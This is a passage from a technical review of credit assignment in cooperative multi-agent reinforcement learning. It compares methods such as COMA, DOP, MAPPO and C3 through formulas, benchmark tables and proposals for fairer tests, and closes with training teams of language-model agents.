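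With varying delays that averaged three steps, removing CoDe's attention to intents lowered performance by 8 to 27 percentage points on three maps, and removing its discount for message age lowered it by 4 to 5. CoDe did slightly worse with fixed delays than with varying ones. Song and colleagues suggest that when all messages are equally old, the discount shrinks them all by the same factor, so each agent relies more on its own information and cooperates less. They also report that CoDe performs poorly under more severe delays because it predicts only a limited number of future actions.

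### Another method called CoDe

CoDe is also the name of an actor-critic method for drones (Huang, Zhang and Huang, 2024). It trains swarms of up to three drones to avoid collisions while saving energy. A central critic estimates the value of the joint action, and subtracting a baseline from that value gives each drone its own advantage.

| | CoDe of Song and colleagues | CoDe of Huang and colleagues |
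|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cooperation despite late messages | Collision avoidance by drones |
| Choice of action | Highest value in the agent's own network | Policy network |
| Source of individual credit | QMIX mixer | Central critic minus a baseline |

The drone method is therefore a relative of COMA. Huang (2023), in *Energy-efficient collision avoidance algorithms for UAV swarms*, bases its credit scheme on difference rewards and counterfactual policy gradients. An early version of the drone paper, *CoDe* (2022), called the method MACA, though it has no connection with Zhao and Xie's method of that name. It defines the advantage as

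Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Q(s without oᵢ, a without aᵢ).

The baseline is the critic's value when the program removes drone i's observation and action from the input. It needs only one extra critic evaluation per drone, and it works for continuous actions because it does not average over alternatives. Since the baseline does not depend on drone i's action, it leaves the mean gradient unchanged. But a real swarm never produces an input with one drone missing, so the critic's output may be arbitrary unless it also trains on such inputs. A poor baseline would add noise to the updates but would not bias them.

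In simulations with two to four drones, the early version earned average rewards 17% to 20% higher than COMA and a method based on Shapley values. The comparison may be unfair to COMA, because the researchers adapted it to continuous actions by computing its baseline as an average over small random changes around an action. If that was the action the drone had just taken, the baseline would stay close to that action's value and cancel most of its credit. The safety results were mixed. With four drones and two obstacles, the early version failed in 12% of 100 test episodes, compared with 14% for COMA and 7% for the Shapley method. Adding an emergency rule that replaces dangerous actions cut the early version's failure rate to 2%.

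The same researchers later replaced the shared reward with a separate one for each drone, based on a map of the obstacles. In *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms*, Huang, Zhang and Huang (2025) write that credit schemes such as the drone CoDe become ineffective as swarms grow. Their method beat COMA, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO in larger swarms. However, only their method trained with the map-based part of the reward, so the tests show the value of that extra guidance but provide little evidence about credit assignment.

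### VDAC: mixing state values

Actor-critic methods can also use value decomposition. In 2021, Su, Adams and Beling introduced Value-Decomposition Actor-Critic (VDAC), which decomposes V instead of Q. Each agent has a local value Vᵢ based on its own observations. A sum or a monotonic mixing network combines these into a team value V_tot, and the temporal-difference error of V_tot trains the local values.

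The actors all use that same temporal-difference error as their advantage. For the two robots, the local values might converge to any two numbers that combine to 5.8. As with any shared advantage, both robots still receive −1.8 when robot 1 waits and robot 2 lifts. VDAC's decomposition divides the value of the situation among the local critics, but it does not separate the effects of each actor's action, which would require a decomposition that includes actions.

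### DOP: how a weighted sum simplifies COMA

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *DOP*, put actions into the decomposition. DOP stands for decomposed off-policy policy gradient. Its critic is a weighted sum:

Q(h, a) = Σ kⱼ(h) Qⱼ(h, aⱼ) + b(h), summed over the agents j

The weights kⱼ are never negative. Learned networks produce them and the offset b from the joint history. COMA's advantage for agent i, with x standing for its possible actions, is

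Aᵢ = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(x | hᵢ) Q(h, (a₋ᵢ, x))

Each teammate's term kⱼQⱼ(h, aⱼ) has the same value in both parts, since aⱼ does not change. So does b. The probabilities of agent i's actions add up to 1, so these terms cancel exactly and only agent i's own remain:

Aᵢ = kᵢ(h) [ Qᵢ(h, aᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(x | hᵢ) Qᵢ(h, x) ]

The advantage no longer contains any teammate's action. The subtracted average is a valid baseline, so it doesn't change the mean policy gradient, which is E[ kᵢQᵢ ∇log πᵢ ], the form that Wang and colleagues use for the update. Keeping the baseline would often be wise, because a constant can move from b into one of the Qᵢ without changing the critic's prediction, and without a baseline that constant adds noise.

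For the robots, the best weighted sum is the VDN column of the earlier table. It gives them the same advantages as ROLA's local critics with exact values, so it reduces noise by the same amount compared with COMA. The sum misjudges by 3.2 points the joint action in which only robot 1 lifts, but the mean gradient is still exactly right.

### The centralised-decentralised mismatch

DOP addresses what Wang and colleagues call the centralised-decentralised mismatch. Each actor chooses actions using only its own history, but an ordinary central critic evaluates those actions together with its teammates' actions. If one agent acts badly or explores, the joint value falls and disturbs the other agents' updates. Their policies may then get worse and disturb the first agent in turn.

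Wang and colleagues describe two ways this does harm. One is that teammates' actions add noise to an agent's gradient. DOP removes this noise. If the agents' terms were independent and similar, the variance would fall roughly in proportion to the number of agents, though Wang and colleagues call these assumptions quite strong.

They also argue, not quite correctly, that an agent's best action becomes less likely if its average value over the teammates' actions is negative. On average, the update depends on whether an action is worth less than the agent's alternatives, and adding a constant to every reward does not change it. When the best action is worth less on average than the alternatives, as B is when teammates mostly play A, DOP does not help, because its agent values rank the actions by the same averages.

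DOP's main guarantee depends on this ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that small updates do not lower the expected return, even if the critic's team values are wrong, as long as it ranks each agent's actions correctly. They assume a separate parameter for every action probability and a critic that fits the true values as closely as it can on data from the current policies. They state the ranking result for any monotonic mixer, but their proof assumes that the mixer's slope does not depend on what the teammates do, which is true of a weighted sum but not of monotonic mixers in general. In the A-and-B game with B at 30%, for example, the best monotonic fit ranks B first even though A is worth more on average (3.5 against 3).

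The assumption about current data matters too, because DOP also trains on replayed experience. An unrestricted Q critic can store a separate value for every joint action, but a sum cannot match them all, and the best fit depends on how often each joint action occurs in the data. If robot 2 lifted only 10% of the time in old data, the best sum would put the value of robot 1's lifting 1.2 points below waiting, even though lifting is 4.4 points better under robot 2's current policy. Correcting the training targets does not remove this error, because it comes from the mix of actions in the data.

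### Learning from replayed experience

DOP corrects for old data with tree backup, which replaces the next stored joint action with an average over all the joint actions the current policies might choose. It also gives less weight to later steps whose stored actions those policies would rarely take. With an ordinary critic, the average requires a value for every joint action, which is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, on the StarCraft map MMM. Because DOP's critic is a weighted sum of agent values, the program can average each agent's values separately and add the results, which requires only 200 values.

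The weights on later steps still shrink quickly in a large team, so DOP computes half of the critic's loss from replayed data and the other half from fresh data with ordinary TD(λ) targets.

A second version of DOP handles continuous actions. Each actor outputs an action, as in MADDPG, and the gradient for agent i depends only on that agent's term kᵢQᵢ. A weighted sum approximates the team value better here than for a discrete choice such as lift or wait. If the value changes smoothly, the combined effect of small changes by several agents is close to the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues show that the error grows only with the square of the distance from the current actions.

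### What DOP's experiments show

Wang and colleagues ran each method 12 times. Their first test was a game in which three agents each choose among 14 actions. The team earns 10 for one particular combination and loses 10 for any other. Agents choosing at random find the right combination once in 2,744 attempts on average, or about four times in the 10,000 steps of training. DOP's value estimates contained extra error, because a sum of agent values cannot represent a reward that depends on all three agents choosing correctly together. But its gradients varied far less than those of COMA and MADDPG, and it learned a better policy. In this game the right action is never worse on average than the alternatives, so the game tests how well a method handles noise, but not whether it can escape a poor local optimum.

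On the StarCraft maps, DOP clearly outperformed COMA, VDN and QMIX. The comparison with COMA is the most informative for credit assignment, because Wang and colleagues also tested a version of DOP that trained only on fresh data and differed from COMA only in its critic. This version performed better than COMA and learned more steadily, even though COMA's critic can represent a wider range of value functions. On a map with many banelings, COMA's policies deteriorated after two million steps, while this version of DOP stayed stable.

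Replayed data brought a further large gain. When tree backup used a sample of 200 joint actions instead of the exact average, it became less efficient as teams grew and eventually did worse than using fresh data alone. QMIX's decomposition is more expressive than DOP's, so expressiveness cannot explain DOP's lead over QMIX.

In one continuous task, five agents had to reach the same landmark, and the team earned a reward of 10 only when all of them had arrived. MADDPG and another method with an undivided critic found successful policies but soon lost them, while DOP kept its policy. In another task, ten agents had to push a millstone clockwise. DOP's agent values became much higher for clockwise pushes, which suggests that it had learned sensible individual credit from the shared reward.

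### Nonlinear critics

A more flexible critic could represent tasks that a weighted sum cannot, but it would make each agent's signal depend on its teammates' actions again. Suppose the team's value is Q₁ × Q₂, with both values non-negative. The slope with respect to Q₁ is then Q₂, so if agent 2's action has zero value, agent 1 gets no signal, however good its own action was. In DOP the slope is kᵢ(h), which doesn't depend on teammates' current actions.

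FACMAC (Peng et al., 2021) keeps this dependence. It uses a nonlinear network to combine the agents' values and computes each actor's gradient through the whole critic, using actions from all the agents' current policies. Because the actors choose the actions, FACMAC does not need to find the best joint action from the agents' separate values, so the critic does not have to be monotonic.

*Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) keeps a monotonic nonlinear critic but changes the actors' update. The method samples joint actions from the current policies, ranks them by the critic's team value, and makes the highest-ranked ones more likely. Joint actions in which a teammate spoils an agent's good action rarely rank near the top, so they have less influence on the update. This update departs from the expected policy gradient and could in principle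 escape the A-and-B trap. If both agents play B 20% of the time, BB makes up 4% of the samples, and a critic that valued it correctly would rank it first. But the best monotonic fit to that data values BB at 1.1 and AA at 5, so the update would favour AA until the agents had tried B more often.

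## Updating the policies and testing whether individual credit helps

An advantage indicates whether an actor should make an action more or less likely, but not by how much. COMA takes one gradient step on each batch and then discards it. A second step on the same batch would be less reliable, because the advantages describe the policies that collected the data, and the first step changed those policies. PPO measures this change, so it can safely take several steps on the same batch.

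### PPO, MAPPO and IPPO

Let ρ be the probability that the current policy gives a stored action, divided by the probability it had when the agent took it. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where A is the advantage and the clip function cuts ρ off at 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At the start ρ is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. Once an action with a positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, the clipped term is the smaller one. It is constant, so the sample stops pushing.

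Suppose ε is 0.2 and robot 1 lifts with probability 0.5. After both robots lift, the shared advantage is 4.2, and this sample raises robot 1's probability of lifting only until it reaches 0.6. The limit would be the same with an advantage of 42. The minimum matters when other samples have lowered the probability. If it had fallen to 0.35, ρ would be 0.7, and the formula would use 0.7 × 4.2 instead of the clipped 0.8 × 4.2. The unclipped term still has a gradient, so the sample can raise the probability again.

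MAPPO applies this objective to each agent, using the agent's own ratio, and averages over the team. It adds a small bonus for randomness in the policies to keep the agents exploring. It computes advantages from a central V critic with generalised advantage estimation, and every agent gets essentially the same advantage. Independent PPO (IPPO) uses the same update but gives its critic only the agent's own observations. The critic's predictions therefore differ between agents, and so do the advantages, but each advantage still measures the whole team's result.

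Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested IPPO without clipping on six StarCraft maps, and it did poorly on all of them. Lowering the learning rate did not make up for removing clipping, so clipping does more than slow the policies down. The researchers suggest that clipping blocks the occasional very harmful update, which matters more when several agents are learning at once.

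### Combining information in the advantage or in the ratio

A multi-agent version of PPO can account for teammates in both the advantage and the probability ratio. HAPPO multiplies the advantage by the ratios of agents that have already updated. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) uses teammates' ratios to coordinate the agents' step sizes, and calls this dynamic credit assignment.

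*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (Zhao and Li, 2026) compares the two options for tasks where each agent has its own reward and the team's reward is the sum. Suppose there are two agents and no baselines. In the first option, agent 1 keeps its own ratio ρ₁ and uses r₁ + r₂ as its advantage. In the second, each agent uses only its own reward, weighted by ρ₁ρ₂, so the objective is the average of ρ₁ρ₂r₁ + ρ₁ρ₂r₂. Agent 1's policy appears in both terms, so its gradient at the first step is the average of (r₁ + r₂)∇log π₁, as in the first option.

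The general result uses two matrices of zeros and ones. Sᴬ marks whose rewards enter each agent's advantage, and Sᴿ marks whose ratios enter each agent's weight. When the gradient is evaluated at the policies that collected the data, its expected value depends on the two matrices only through their product, SᴿSᴬ. Including the whole team in both matrices multiplies the gradient by the number of agents, so a fair comparison requires adjusting the step size.

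The noise differs once the policies have moved, because rewards add up while ratios multiply. If χⱼ² is the variance of agent j's ratio, the variance of the product is

(1 + χ₁²)(1 + χ₂²) … (1 + χₙ²) − 1.

When robot 1's probability of lifting rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its ratio is 1.2 if it lifts and 0.8 if it doesn't, with a variance of 0.04. If ten agents each change this much, the product of their ratios has a variance of 0.48. With 196 agents, the variance is about 2,180.

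The gradient is biased if agent i's advantage leaves out the reward of an agent that i's action affects, while including rewards the action cannot affect usually adds noise without changing the gradient's mean. Zhao and Li conclude that the error is smallest when the advantage covers exactly the agents whose rewards depend on agent i. This does not always hold, since leaving out a weakly affected agent can reduce the total error if that agent's reward is noisy enough.

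The agents trained in four small games. In one, an action benefits the agent that takes it but harms the next two agents on a ring. Agents that considered only their own rewards ended with a team return of −159, while also considering just their nearest neighbours' rewards raised it to 158. In the other three games, an agent's own reward already reflected much of its effect on others, and considering other agents' rewards made little difference.

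A larger test used a simulated road grid with 196 traffic lights, each with its own reward for keeping traffic moving. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Rewards in the advantage | Ratios in the weight | Team return | Average queue | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 1,653 | 6.8 | 298 |
| Up to two junctions away | Own | 1,664 | 6.5 | 259 |
| All 196 | Own | 1,068 | 15.6 | 969 |
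| Own | All 196 | 1,071 | 15.6 | 946 |

With all 196 rewards in the advantage, the lights learned almost nothing. Zhao and Li treat the last row as evidence that products of ratios are too noisy, but the noise may come from the rewards instead. By their own theorem, multiplying all the ratios also brings all 196 rewards into each light's gradient, so the third and fourth rows start from the same noisy update, and their results are nearly identical. The small games give cleaner evidence because both versions there used the team's total reward and differed only in the ratio. With ordinary settings, the full product did no measurable harm with up to 160 agents and reduced the return by 4% to 8% with 320. With smaller batches and a learning rate fifty times higher, PPO clipped 20% to 45% of the products in the largest teams, and the return fell in two of the four games.

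Zhao and Li also say that a product of ratios has no benefit to justify its noise, which is true only at the first step of an update. At later steps, the product corrects for what teammates have just learned, which is why HAPPO uses it. This correction is minor when the steps are small, and large steps make the noise severe, so keeping one ratio per agent is still sensible advice for large teams.

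If the environment provides only one reward for the whole team, there are no separate rewards to choose from, so only the advice about ratios applies. The traffic test still suggests that individual credit is useful, since an advantage based on the whole team's reward failed in a very large team. But the methods that succeeded there had separate rewards from the start, so much of the credit had already been assigned.

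### Shared advantages often beat COMA

In the original StarCraft experiments, COMA did better than methods with a shared advantage. In later benchmarks it has mostly done worse than them, and Amato writes that COMA "isn't widely used since newer methods tend to outperform it."

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) compared nine methods on 25 tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. They tuned every method by grid search on one task in each environment and used the best settings for that environment's other tasks. One of the methods, MAA2C, has a central V critic and a shared advantage, and like COMA it uses each batch for only one update. The table gives returns over five runs, with 95% intervals, at the point in training where each method's average was highest.

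| Task | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: cover landmarks without colliding | −204.3 ± 6.3 | −129.9 ± 1.6 | −133.5 ± 3.1 | −133.9 ± 3.7 |
| StarCraft: 3 stalkers and 5 zealots a side | 18.9 ± 1.0 | 20.0 ± 0.1 | 20.4 ± 1.1 | 13.4 ± 2.1 |
| StarCraft: the "corridor" map | 7.8 ± 0.2 | 9.0 ± 0.3 | 17.1 ± 4.4 | 18.0 ± 3.4 |
| Foraging: 4 agents, 5 food items | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.67 ± 0.22 |
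| Warehouse: 4 robots deliver shelves | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 32.5 ± 9.8 | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 31.8 ± 10.7 |

Six of the 25 tasks were simple matrix games, in which the four methods scored about the same. COMA scored lowest in 18 of the other 19. The exception was the battle with stalkers and zealots, where it beat IPPO.

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, chose tasks without opponents, partly because they suspected that researchers had fitted their methods too closely to StarCraft. They ran COMA, MAA2C and MAPPO five times each with a software library's default settings and no extensive tuning. They did not include IPPO. The intervals here are 75% intervals:

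| Task | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: 7 agents on a 30 × 30 grid | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Warehouse: 4 robots, hard version | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 6.9 ± 7.1 | 17.1 ± 5.3 |
| Spread: 5 agents | −2,003 ± 51 | −2,313 ± 222 | −1,910 ± 43 |
| Spread: 8 agents | −6,249 ± 45 | −5,962 ± 66 | −5,926 ± 38 |
| Overcooked: cramped kitchen | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 286.8 ± 9.3 | 280.0 ± 0.0 |
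| Overcooked: kitchen with unequal sides | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 487.8 ± 107.6 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Entombed Cooperative: escape through a maze | 7.7 ± 1.7 | 6.6 ± 0.1 | 6.6 ± 0.1 |

COMA again did badly overall, though it was competitive in Spread and had a higher average than the other two in the maze. It took about as long to train as MAA2C, roughly an hour on the foraging tasks and nine hours in the warehouse. In the unequal kitchen, MAA2C scored 488 and MAPPO scored 0.3 even though both use a shared advantage, so a large gap between two methods does not necessarily come from how they assign credit.

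A shared advantage can also work with fairly large teams. When Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO on 23 StarCraft maps, their better version's median win rate over six runs was at least 84% on every map. On the largest map, where 27 marines fight 30, it won 94% of battles.

### Why COMA falls behind

In the benchmarks, reusing each batch several times does not explain why MAPPO and IPPO do better than COMA. MAA2C uses each batch once and still beat COMA on most tasks. Zhao and Xie also put COMA's advantage function into the same PPO framework as MAPPO, with the same clipping and data reuse. This version won at most 7% of battles on any of 11 StarCraft maps, while MAPPO won between 40% and 99.5%.

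The two methods in that comparison also shared the same exploration settings, so those settings are unlikely to be the cause. However, the advantage affects which actions agents try next. An agent that gets a few misleading advantages early may abandon a good action before it has enough data to judge it. None of these studies measured how much COMA's agents explored, so this explanation remains untested.

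Errors in the critic are a more likely cause. COMA needs values for actions that the agent didn't take, while MAA2C and MAPPO only need to predict the return from the current situation. The warehouse results in the 2020 benchmark fit this explanation. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, all five methods that learn action values scored at most 1.2, and all four that learn only V scored at least 26. The other four action-value methods trained for a tenth as many steps, but COMA trained for as many as MAA2C. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that critics with such large inputs need more frequent rewards than the warehouse provides. They also report very high variance in COMA's advantages.

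Zhao and Xie's experiments give more direct evidence because they compare baselines using the same critic. Agents trained with COMA's baseline almost never won a battle, while those trained with a baseline that averages over the whole team's actions did about as well as MAPPO. This comparison is close to the control that the original COMA experiments lacked. The critic only adds up separate contributions from the agents' actions, so the teammates' contributions cancel out of COMA's advantage. If the program takes both terms of the advantage from the critic, as the published formula does, noise from teammates' current actions can't explain the failure, but errors in the learned action values could.

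Kim and colleagues likewise blame COMA's one-step estimates. However, none of these studies compared the critic's values for untried actions with what would have happened if the agents had taken them. Critic error therefore has more indirect support than the other explanations, but still lacks a direct test.

Zhao and Xie mention another proposed cause, relative overgeneralisation. This may limit COMA's performance, but it doesn't explain why MAPPO does better, because with exact values both methods have the same expected gradient and face the same problem.

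Implementation details can greatly change results. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that IPPO won 80% of battles on the corridor map, while published results for an early MAPPO showed 0%. They concluded that central information could do harm. Yu and colleagues later won 100% with MAPPO and 98% with IPPO on the same map, after rescaling the critic's targets and carefully choosing its inputs and the amount of data reuse. COMA's results vary too. With three stalkers and five zealots on each side, it earned 93% of MAPPO's return in the 2020 benchmark but won only 0.5% of battles in Zhao and Xie's test. Return and win rate are different measures, but the gap suggests that some implementations of COMA are much weaker than others.

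MAPPO's version of PPO usually rescales each batch of advantages to a standard deviation of 1, which could hurt COMA in particular. COMA's advantages shrink as the policies settle, so rescaling would enlarge any remaining critic errors. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by switching the rescaling off.

Many benchmark tasks may also need little individual credit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a StarCraft battle lets agents replace one difficult simultaneous decision with a series of easier ones. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, which examined agents trained with IPPO and MAPPO on 37 tasks. In three newer StarCraft-style tasks, they found no sign that agents coordinated their actions within a single time step beyond what their current observations would explain. In two of the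 three, an agent's past behaviour helped predict what a teammate would do next. Memory clearly improved the return in only 16 of the 37 tasks.

These measurements are only indirect evidence about credit, because they describe how agents behave, not how hard it is to work out each agent's contribution. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) points out that researchers call a task cooperative whenever it has a shared reward, even if the agents don't need one another to succeed. If a task needs little individual credit, COMA has little to gain there. That would explain a tie between COMA and MAPPO, but not why COMA scored 1 in the warehouse when MAPPO scored 49.

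### A fair test of individual credit

A useful comparison changes only the advantage and keeps the actors, critic design, update rule, number of environment steps and computing time the same. If the individual method needs a Q critic, the control should use that critic too, with a baseline that averages over all the agents' actions. A well-tuned MAPPO should be a second control, because the Q critic may hurt both versions, and the first comparison wouldn't show this.

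Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for each method, with the same number of runs per setting. Batch size should be one of those settings, since a larger batch also averages out the noise that individual credit is meant to remove. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO learned poor policies when its batches were too small and could waste experience when they were larger than necessary. A credit method might therefore reach the same final score as MAPPO with less data, a difference that would appear in learning curves but not in a table of final scores.

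If the simulator can save and restore its state, researchers can check the critic's counterfactuals directly. They restore a state, change one agent's action, keep the teammates' actions fixed for that step, and let everyone follow their current policies afterwards. The average difference in return is what the critic is supposed to predict. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, estimating one difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 200 independent replays of each action. Using the same random numbers for both actions often reduces the number of replays needed. The sample should include rarely chosen actions, because the critic has the least data on them. Reporting how often the critic gets the sign of the difference right is also useful, since a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

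*Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) uses a kind of replay during training that needs less computation than full replays. It simulates one step for each alternative action, and a V critic estimates the rest of the return. Five agents with ten actions each need about 50 of these one-step branches per time step. This gives individual credit without a Q critic, but errors in V can distort that credit, so full replays are a better check.

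The number of agents should vary as well, because the main argument for individual credit is that a shared advantage gets noisier as the team grows. The Spread results do not show the expected pattern. MAPPO's penalty was smaller than COMA's by 17% with four agents, and by about 5% with five and with eight. But adding agents to Spread also adds landmarks and collisions, so a cleaner test would add agents whose actions affect neither the reward nor the other agents. With an exact critic, COMA would give these extra agents an advantage of zero, and the useful agents should learn about as fast as before, whereas a shared advantage would give the extra agents advantages unrelated to their actions.

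Five runs per method are often too few. Suppose each method's win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five runs each, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 6.3 points, so a real lead of 10 points could easily be missed. With 20 runs each, the standard error falls to 3.2 points. The confidence level of the reported interval also matters, because a 75% interval from five runs is about half as wide as a 95% interval. Papadopoulos and colleagues also used the best late policy from each run, which tends to overstate the performance of methods whose results fluctuate.

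Tessera and colleagues set a better example. They trained each method ten times and paired runs that started from the same random seed. They reported the average of the middle half of the scores, which a few extreme runs cannot distort, with 95% confidence intervals computed by resampling.

### Signs of failure

Advantages may be near zero for every agent because the policies have settled, so that each agent nearly always takes the same action. The agents may also be duplicating one another's work, as in the button example, or the critic's output may not depend on the action it receives as input. The spread of the critic's values across an agent's possible actions can help distinguish these causes. A wide spread with small advantages suggests that the policy has settled. If the spread is narrow but replays show that the action matters, the critic is failing to capture the action's effect.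 These checks should use the advantages before any rescaling, which would hide how small they are.

An idle agent can go unnoticed because it receives the same reward as its teammates. *Coordination Matters* recommends measuring how the team divides useful work, along with inactivity and duplicated effort. A simple follow-up test replaces one trained agent with one that does nothing. If the return stays the same, the trained agent was idle or redundant. This is not always a failure of credit assignment, since some tasks don't need the whole team. Repeating the test on a task that needs every agent, such as foraging for food that all the agents must lift together, rules out that explanation.

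A third warning sign is a lead that disappears when someone tunes the baseline, as IPPO's 80-point lead over MAPPO did on the corridor map. Researchers can check for this by plotting each method's best score against the number of settings tried. If the shared-advantage curve is still rising when tuning stops, the lead may come more from unfinished tuning than from better credit assignment.

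## Assigning credit in teams of language-model agents

In a team of language models, one model might plan a solution, another carry it out and a third check it, with a single reward for the result. The main difference from robots or StarCraft units is the size of the actions. A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and one action is usually a whole message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁶⁰ possible messages of 512 tokens. COMA can't compute its baseline here because it needs a value for every action an agent could take. The reward also often comes only at the end, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

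The policy gradient needs little change. A message's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token gets the message's advantage. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats whole responses as actions because rewards in language tasks usually apply to complete responses.

Text also makes it easy to replay a decision, which StarCraft did not allow. A program can cut off a transcript before any message, insert a different one and let the team continue. It can then measure the alternative's outcome, whereas COMA had to rely on a critic's prediction.

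### C3: trying other messages

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use replay in a method called C3. It works as follows:

1. The team completes a task with its current policies, and the program records everything the agents read and write.
2. The program restores the transcript up to a chosen message and samples several alternatives from the agent that wrote it.
3. The later agents finish the task once or more after each alternative. The average final reward is the alternative's estimated value.
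4. The advantage of each alternative is its value minus the average value of the others.

Suppose four alternative messages earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. A leave-one-out baseline subtracts the average reward of the other three messages, so each successful message gets an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each failed one gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. This baseline is valid because it excludes the message's own reward. Subtracting the average of all four would give 1/2 and −1/2. If every group has four messages, the only effect is to make the updates a quarter smaller.

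In the training experiments, a Reasoner writes a plan for a maths problem and an Actor writes the solution. For each problem, C3 samples two plans and four solutions to each plan. The eight solutions provide credit for both agents (the rewards here are invented):

| | Rewards of its four solutions | Advantage of the plan | Advantage of a correct solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
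| Plan A | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Plan B | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/3 |

C3 makes plan A more likely and its wrong solutions less likely. A shared advantage would make the plan and the solution in each run either both more likely or both less likely.

COMA keeps the teammates' actions fixed, while C3 fixes only the earlier messages and lets later agents respond to the new message. In a chain of agents, C3 therefore estimates the terms of the advantage decomposition lemma, taking the agents in the order they write. If the values are exact, the credits in a run add up to the final reward minus the team's expected reward on that task.

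Methods for training single models already used replay. VinePPO, for example, estimates the value of a reasoning step by sampling completions from it. AT-GRPO, a multi-agent method, samples alternatives as C3 does, but it scores each by an immediate reward and continues only from the best one. It can therefore miss a message that helps only after other agents use it.

### What replay requires

C3's estimates are unbiased only if the program can restore everything that affects the rest of the run. The record must include tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. If a tool gives random results, the program can draw new ones, which adds noise but no bias. But if an agent has changed a live website that the program cannot reset, the replay starts from a different situation and the estimates may be biased. The program must also fix the number of continuations before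 seeing any results.

Even with perfect replay, the estimates contain sampling noise. Let n be the number of alternatives, B the total number of continuations at that point, and σ² the variance of the final reward after a given message. The noise in each advantage has variance

σ²n² / (B(n − 1)).

If every alternative succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25. With four alternatives and one continuation each, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58, so an advantage of 2/3 could easily be luck. With four continuations per alternative, the standard deviation falls to 0.29.

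The number of agents does not appear in this formula. Chen and colleagues checked the formula at the first message of six workflows with 2 to 10 messages, and the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the prediction. But useful credit also requires real differences between the alternatives. To measure reliability, they split the four continuations of each alternative into two halves and compared the resulting rankings. A reliability of 1 means the halves agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

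| Workflow | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, one message each | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| 2 agents, two messages each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

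In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its choice of words hardly affects the answer. Its true advantages are close to zero, but C3 would still train it on the noise in their estimates. By the same variance estimates, reaching a reliability of 0.6 would take roughly 200 continuations of each alternative, 100 in each half, and every continuation requires nine new messages.

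The computation required also grows with the square of the chain's length. With four alternatives at every point and four continuations of each, a ten-agent chain needs 40 alternatives and 720 later messages for each problem. In short chains, however, replay can save computation because it reuses the earlier messages. The tree of two plans and eight solutions contains 10 messages, compared with 16 in eight separate runs.

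### Replay against a learned critic

Chen and colleagues also used replays to check a learned critic, which the StarCraft studies had not done. They trained the critic to score individual plans on 400 problems, with four plans per problem and four continuations per plan. On 100 other problems, they compared the critic's rankings with the results of 16 new continuations per plan. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for the critic and 0.69 for C3 with four continuations. Two independent sets of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score this test could show.

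The comparison is not entirely equal, because C3 tried each plan on the problem itself, while the critic had to generalise from other problems. The critic was also a small language model. Training it on up to four times as much data did not close the gap, but a larger model might have done better.

Chen and colleagues then trained the Reasoner and Actor with C3, MAPPO and MAGRPO. Liu, Liang and colleagues, in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MAGRPO as a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. MAGRPO compares team runs in the same way and, in this test, gave every message in a run the same advantage. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five training runs:

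| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

Only the MATH500 lead over MAGRPO is clear, at 8.3 points with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 9.1. AIME has just 30 problems, and the untrained model already solves most of the elementary problems in CMATH and GSM8K.

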